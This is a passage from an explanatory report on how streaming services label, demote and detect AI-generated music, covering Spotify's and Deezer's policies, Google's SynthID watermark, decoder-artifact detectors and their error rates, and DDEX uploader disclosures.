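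Someone who uploads 100 Lyria songs a day would be an obvious target for that system, but it would probably keep recommending someone who uploads one a month that listeners usually play to the end.

### How other services decide

Deezer applies its rule to the recording instead of the artist. If its detector identifies a track as fully AI-generated, Deezer labels it and keeps it out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Listeners can also hide these tracks. According to Michigan Public, Deezer removed them from playlists partly to find out how many people would still choose to play them. Moussallam saw no growth in real listening, though removing songs from playlists also makes them harder to discover.

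The two rules give opposite results in three of these four cases:

| Artist's public identity | Music | Does Spotify's badge apply? | Does Deezer exclude the music, if its detector works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic invented singer | Fully AI-generated | Yes | Yes |
| Photorealistic invented singer | Made entirely by humans | Yes | No |
| Cartoon avatar | Fully AI-generated | No | Yes |
| Real person | Unedited Lyria songs | No | Yes |

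Deezer's rule fits Lee's complaint better, because he objected to the music, but it depends on a detector that can make mistakes. Spotify's reviewers decide whether an artist is a real person, which seems easier, and the company argued that it could "make a clear determination" on that question.

Apple Music has its own detector, but its public labels depend mainly on what artists and distributors disclose, as Paul reported. According to *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026), Apple and Amazon focus on checks before music enters their catalogues, including strict labelling requirements. Houghton mentions no rule at either company against recommending a properly labelled AI song.

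Tidal tags music it identifies as almost entirely AI-generated and pays no royalties on it. That removes most of the financial reason to upload such songs, but a tag alone wouldn't keep them out of playlists. YouTube Music, Google's own service, had also introduced AI labels by October, according to McNeal.

Spotify has promised to exclude AI Personas, slop and spam from editorial playlists, but a fully AI-generated song by a real person isn't necessarily any of these. Houghton writes that Spotify excludes fully synthetic tracks from those playlists, which makes its policy sound closer to Deezer's than it is.

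### Has Spotify done too little or too much?

Four days after Spotify announced the badge, Daniel John of Creative Bloq blamed the company for the whole problem in *Spotify's AI debacle is a mess of its own making* (John, 2026). According to the subheading, infinite content "isn't necessarily a good thing". Spotify didn't create the song generators, and other services receive the same uploads. But the timing supports John's criticism, because Spotify's badges appeared about 15 months after Deezer began tagging AI music in June 2025.

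In *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, Engadget's Kris Holt (2026) made a similar complaint about the October update, pointing out that Spotify had removed 50 million tracks from recommendations without necessarily deleting them. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a better Discover Weekly, but it matters more to musicians because a track that stays on the service can still collect royalties through bots or users' playlists.

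Spotify doesn't appear to have published the share of recommended plays that went to AI songs before and after its changes. That share would help show whether listeners now hear fewer AI songs, which Spotify's 50 million figure and its thousands of badges don't measure.

Ben Geudens, who writes the newsletter Popular AI, thinks Spotify has gone too far. In *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, Geudens (2026) accepts that listeners may want to know when an artist is artificial, but thinks a label is enough. Spotify already learns from what people skip and already has rules against spam. If everyone skips a song after seven seconds, the recommender can bury it regardless of who made it. In Geudens's view, excluding AI artists as a group protects a "production class" rather than listeners' taste.

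Spotify's own explanation partly supports this. It justified the badge by saying that listeners dislike finding out that a seemingly human artist is AI-generated, which is a good argument for a label. But it justified the exclusion by saying that its programming is "focused on elevating music from authentic artists building careers in music". That policy is openly about who makes the music. Many listeners may agree with it, but it doesn't exclude songs because listeners dislike them.

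In its October update, Spotify reported that the tracks people skipped, ignored or rejected were "consistently ones identified as slop or spam". This is a weaker answer to Geudens than it looks, because listeners' reactions were among the signals Spotify used to identify slop and spam, so some overlap was inevitable. And if people reliably skip these tracks, the ordinary recommender should already be learning to avoid them, as Geudens argues.

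Skips record only how people respond to a song given what they know at the time, a limitation Geudens doesn't address. In Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's experiment, a calm Suno piece was the favourite until people learned that AI had made it. Someone who plays such a song to the end on Spotify may feel cheated when they look up the singer, but the recommender has already counted the play in the song's favour. Geudens would rightly reply that people who dislike a song only after seeing a label aren't judging its quality, but people can reasonably care about more than quality when they choose music.

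If people noticed it, a visible label would let their skips reflect that preference too, and listeners who don't mind AI music could keep discovering it. The simplest compromise would be a setting that lets each person choose whether Spotify recommends AI artists to them. Spotify's exception for people who follow an AI Persona is a crude version of this, since they first have to find one they like.

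## Can a streaming service recognise a song made with Lyria?

A streaming service could probably recognise most unedited Lyria songs by looking for SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark, but none appears to have said it does. Services use AI-music detectors, which work from the sound alone, but there is little public evidence on how well they recognise Lyria 3 Pro songs. The other method is to ask the person who uploads the song.

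MusicRadar wrote in February that the watermark should make it "fairly easy" for Spotify and other platforms to flag Lyria tracks. That would be true if the watermark is still intact when the song reaches the platform and the platform can read it.

### How Google marks a song

An audio watermark is a pattern hidden in the sound. In a simple version, software follows a secret pattern to make a song very slightly louder or quieter at thousands of points. Nobody can hear any single change, and a computer couldn't pick one out either, because the loudness of music varies far more than that. But a program that knows the pattern can detect the watermark by adding up the evidence from all the points.

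Suppose there are 10,000 points, the music's ordinary random variation at each is 1 unit, and each hidden change is 0.05 units. When the program compares the song with the pattern, the hidden changes all count in the same direction and add up to 500. The random variation mostly cancels out, leaving a total of around 100 (the square root of 10,000). The watermark therefore produces a score about five times as large as chance usually would.

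SynthID is more sophisticated and uses two neural networks, one to add the watermark and another to find it. When Google DeepMind (2023) introduced the first Lyria model, it explained that SynthID converts the audio into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. The system adds the watermark to the spectrogram and then converts it back into sound.

AIPressRoom's *Google is embedding inaudible watermarks right into its AI generated music* reports that the company said at the time that the mark should still be detectable after someone compresses a track, changes its speed or adds noise. In March 2026, Google repeated that people could identify Lyria 3's audio "even after the audio has been modified". Surviving compression is particularly useful because streaming services compress most of what they play. But Google doesn't appear to have published error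 rates for SynthID on music, so outsiders can't tell how often it fails.

Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) suggested in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* that watermarks in general could stop most ordinary users from spreading unlicensed AI music, but they called the technique "far from flawless".

### Who can look for the watermark

By March, anyone could upload a recording to Gemini and ask whether it contained Google's SynthID watermark, as Android Authority's *Your phone may soon let you know* (2026) explained. Google also had a dedicated website, SynthID Detector, but only selected testers could use it. On 7 October, Kohli announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026) that Google was opening the site to everyone. According to Google's original announcement, *SynthID Detector*, the site also shows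 which segments of an audio file contain the watermark.

That is enough for a journalist or a curious listener. A streaming service would need an automatic check, since Deezer alone was receiving about 170,000 tracks a day in April. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that organisations could register for early access to a Google tool that lets their own software run the check. The report only gave details about images, so the tool may not have accepted songs.

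No streaming service or distributor appears to have announced that it scans incoming songs for SynthID. Some may do it privately, and Google could do it on YouTube Music on its own. Android Authority found unreleased text in Google's Android app that would tell people when "all or part" of a song they looked up came from Google AI. MusicRadar was therefore right that the technology could make flagging easy, but there is no sign that Spotify has used it.

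Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, wrote that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. The watermark no longer proves that the AI was Google's, because other companies have adopted the system. Google DeepMind's current product page, *Google SynthID*, lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as partners, with Apple to follow, and InfoQ also named ElevenLabs.

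Suno isn't on either list. If the check finds nothing, the song could have been made by a person or with Suno, or it could be a Lyria song that has lost its watermark. Suno made more than 90% of the most popular AI tracks in the review that Music Business Worldwide cited, so a service that relied on SynthID alone would miss most of the AI music its listeners hear.

### The traces a decoder leaves

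An AI-music detector looks for traces left by the generator's decoder, so it can work without the cooperation of the generator's maker. The decoder is the part of a music generation model that turns a compressed representation of the audio into sound.

Afchar and colleagues thought these traces would be easier to recognise than a model's musical style. They took 25,000 tracks from an open archive of human music, compressed each one and reconstructed it with nine decoder settings. Each copy had the same music and bitrate as its original, so a classifier trained on these pairs couldn't rely on differences such as genre. The best version was 99.8% accurate on tracks it hadn't trained on. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, a complete song generator that uses one of the same decoders.

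In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), Deezer's researchers worked out where such traces come from:

1. A decoder receives far fewer values per second than finished audio needs, so it expands them in several stages.
2. At each stage, a common technique is to insert zeros between the existing values and then smooth over the gaps.
3. Inserting zeros copies the signal's spectrum at regular intervals. The copies include the strong peak that the spectrum usually has at zero frequency.
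4. Smoothing rarely removes the copies completely, so small peaks remain in the finished song.

A decoder called Encodec, for example, has four stages that multiply the number of values by 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 in total. To produce 48,000 samples a second, it starts with 150 values a second. Peaks can therefore appear at 161 frequencies, spaced 150 hertz apart from 0 to 24,000. Nothing in particular would cause a human recording to contain such a regular series.

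To find the peaks, the researchers average a song's spectrum over its whole length, which blurs the melody, and subtract a baseline so that only narrow peaks stand out. They then train a logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each frequency a weight. Frequencies where AI songs tend to have peaks get positive weights, and a high enough total means the song is probably AI. The formula has about 10,000 weights, but it performed about as well as a neural network with 20 million.

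The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on the music it learned from. The researchers trained one design four times, varying the music or the random starting point, and found peaks in the same places each time. A detector may therefore keep working when a company retrains its model, but fail when it redesigns the decoder. Deezer's formula caught every song from the version of Udio it was trained on, but only 39.8% of songs from another version.

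This makes it hard to predict how well a detector will do on Lyria, because Google hasn't published the design of Lyria 3's decoder. Deezer's researchers couldn't include SoundStream, which many of Google's models use, in their first study because no trained version was publicly available.

Deezer could get around this by using finished songs. Deezer (2026) says that it can add practically any similar generator if it has suitable examples, and that it has made progress on detecting songs without them. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 tracks from each generator they studied in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, and 5,000 full Lyria songs would cost only $400 at Google's price for developers. Deezer may well have done this already, although it doesn't list Lyria among the generators it recognises. Quicksilver, a browser extension that checks songs as they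 play, concentrates on Suno and Udio, according to UChicago News' *Is that song AI-generated?*.

### How accurate are detectors?

Deezer advertises 99.8% accuracy and estimates that it misses 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks. At 75,000 AI tracks a day, it would miss 150. The estimate presumably applies to generators Deezer knows about, since it can't easily count songs from one it has never noticed.

The closest thing to an independent test on Lyria is *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), which compared 11 detectors on more than 361,000 tracks, including human music and songs from ten generators. One of these generators was Lyria RealTime, a related Google model that produces a continuous stream of music.

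Their version of Deezer's published method had a balanced accuracy of 97.6%, the average of its scores on human and AI tracks, but it missed 15.6% of the Lyria RealTime tracks. A commercial detector from the French company Ircam Amplify missed 79.2% of them, compared with 28.9% of AI tracks overall. A detector can therefore do much worse on Google's music than its overall score suggests. These percentages may not apply to Lyria 3 Pro, which could leave different traces.

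The 97.6% figure doesn't show that Deezer exaggerates. Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues explain on the code page for *AI-Music Detection* that the published method is only one component of the detector Deezer uses. *ArtifactBench* (2026) also warns against comparing headline accuracies from different studies, because researchers use different training music, audio lengths and ways of setting the threshold.

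Edited songs are harder to recognise. After some common edits, the first Deezer detector missed nearly all the AI audio from certain decoders, though it still recognised human recordings. It seemed to check for particular traces of AI generation and class any audio without them as human. Liu and colleagues found that Deezer's published method missed between 5% and 94% of edited AI tracks, depending on the edit.

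Developers can fix such weaknesses once they know about them. Dugelay and colleagues, who include two Deezer researchers, designed a small detector that stays almost perfectly accurate after one common type of edit. Afchar and colleagues found that further training on edited audio, or on audio from a new decoder, could reliably restore high accuracy. But they expected new edits and generators to keep appearing and compared maintaining a detector to updating antivirus software.

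### How many human songs would a detector flag?

Wrongly flagging a song as AI can seriously harm the person who made it, while missing an AI song does very little harm to other musicians. Deezer stops recommending tracks that its detector identifies as fully AI-generated, and Tidal pays no royalties on music it tags as almost entirely AI.

In April, 44% of Deezer's 170,000 daily uploads were AI tracks, which left about 95,000 others. If all of those were human-made and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, that would be about 950 tracks a day, or nearly 350,000 a year.

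Almost all of the detector's flags would still be right. If it caught 99.8% of the AI tracks, only about 1.3% of flagged songs would be human. In January 2025, when Deezer received 10,000 AI tracks and 90,000 others a day, the same detector would have wrongly flagged 900 songs a day, or about 8% of its flags. A flag is more reliable now because AI music is more common, but the 950 human songs would still be wrongly flagged.

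Deezer says on *Detect AI music*, its page for business customers, that its real false-alarm rate is much lower, at below 0.01%. Liu and colleagues also tested detectors on 8,672 human tracks uploaded before 2010, from an archive the detectors hadn't been trained on. The table shows how many false alarms each rate would produce among 95,000 human tracks.

| False-alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | Human tracks flagged a day |
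|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Deezer's claim about its own detector | fewer than 10 |
| 1% | The example above | 950 |
| 5.6% | Deezer's published method, as tested by Liu and colleagues | about 5,300 |
| Over 40% | Most other detectors in the same test | over 38,000 |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic for a service that trains a detector on its own catalogue, because these detectors were tested on unfamiliar music. But some detectors in the last row had been more than 99% accurate in the study's main test. A service choosing a detector for its advertised accuracy should first test it on human-made music from its own catalogue.

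Dynamoi, a company that sells music promotion, reports in *Can Spotify Detect AI Music?* (2026) that Spotify's head of policy called AI detectors imperfect, with "lots of false positives". Spotify does use them against slop and spam, but only alongside other evidence.

### Asking the uploader

DDEX, a standards organisation founded in 2006, defines the messages that distributors send to streaming services with each release. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, says the format is used worldwide. In September 2025, DDEX added fields for AI. According to Interspace Music, the standard has separate entries for vocals, instruments, composition and post-production, rather than a single yes-or-no entry.

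If the person who made the road-trip song with Lyria uploads it through DistroKid, they can declare that AI made the vocals, instruments and composition. DistroKid includes this in the data it sends to Spotify, which shows it in the song's credits. We Rave You (2026) pointed out that Spotify didn't need a new system, because the data already included details such as the songwriter's name.

DistroKid asks for a credit when AI generated the audio, lyrics or composition. Musicians don't need one for pitch correction or AI-assisted mixing. Apple Music also shows the credits.

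Disclosure can reveal uses of AI that can't be detected in the audio. If a musician asks Gemini for lyrics and sings them into a microphone, the recording contains no watermark or decoder traces. But disclosure works only if the uploader is honest, and the people who flood services with songs have the least reason to be. Honest uploaders may also make mistakes, for instance by not realising that a backing track they bought was AI-generated. A blank disclosure field is therefore almost no evidence that a song was made without AI.

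### Which method answers which question?

| Question | SynthID | AI-music detector | DDEX disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Lyria make it? | Strong evidence if the watermark is there | Possibly, if the detector has learned Lyria's traces | Not from the AI fields described above, which cover parts of the song |
| Did any model make it? | Only if the model's maker uses SynthID | Usually, for models the detector knows | Yes, if the uploader is honest |
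| How much of the song is AI? | Shows which segments are marked, but apparently not which instruments | Not reliably | Yes, by type of contribution, if the uploader is honest |

The last question is the hardest to answer from audio. Deezer labels songs as fully AI-generated, but its head of research, Manuel Moussallam, said in TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers* that "we can't really say that we only detect fully AI-generated songs". He said the detector measures how strong the traces of AI are. It can't tell whether a person wrote the lyrics, or whether the traces come from the voice or the instruments.

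A detector could correctly find AI throughout the audio of Telisha Jones's songs as Xania Monet without showing that she wrote the words. If François K kept one Lyria sound in his unreleased song and made the rest himself, SynthID could show that Google AI was involved, but a service would be wrong to treat the whole song as Lyria's.

Researchers are trying to detect AI in individual stems, the separate recordings of vocals, drums and other parts of a song. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) looks for the AI-made parts of a mix, and *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) tries to estimate their proportion. Moussallam said Deezer was working on this too, because more musicians were using AI for part of their work. Until such tools are reliable, a service that wants to treat those musicians differently from people who upload unedited Lyria songs will have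 to rely partly on what uploaders disclose.
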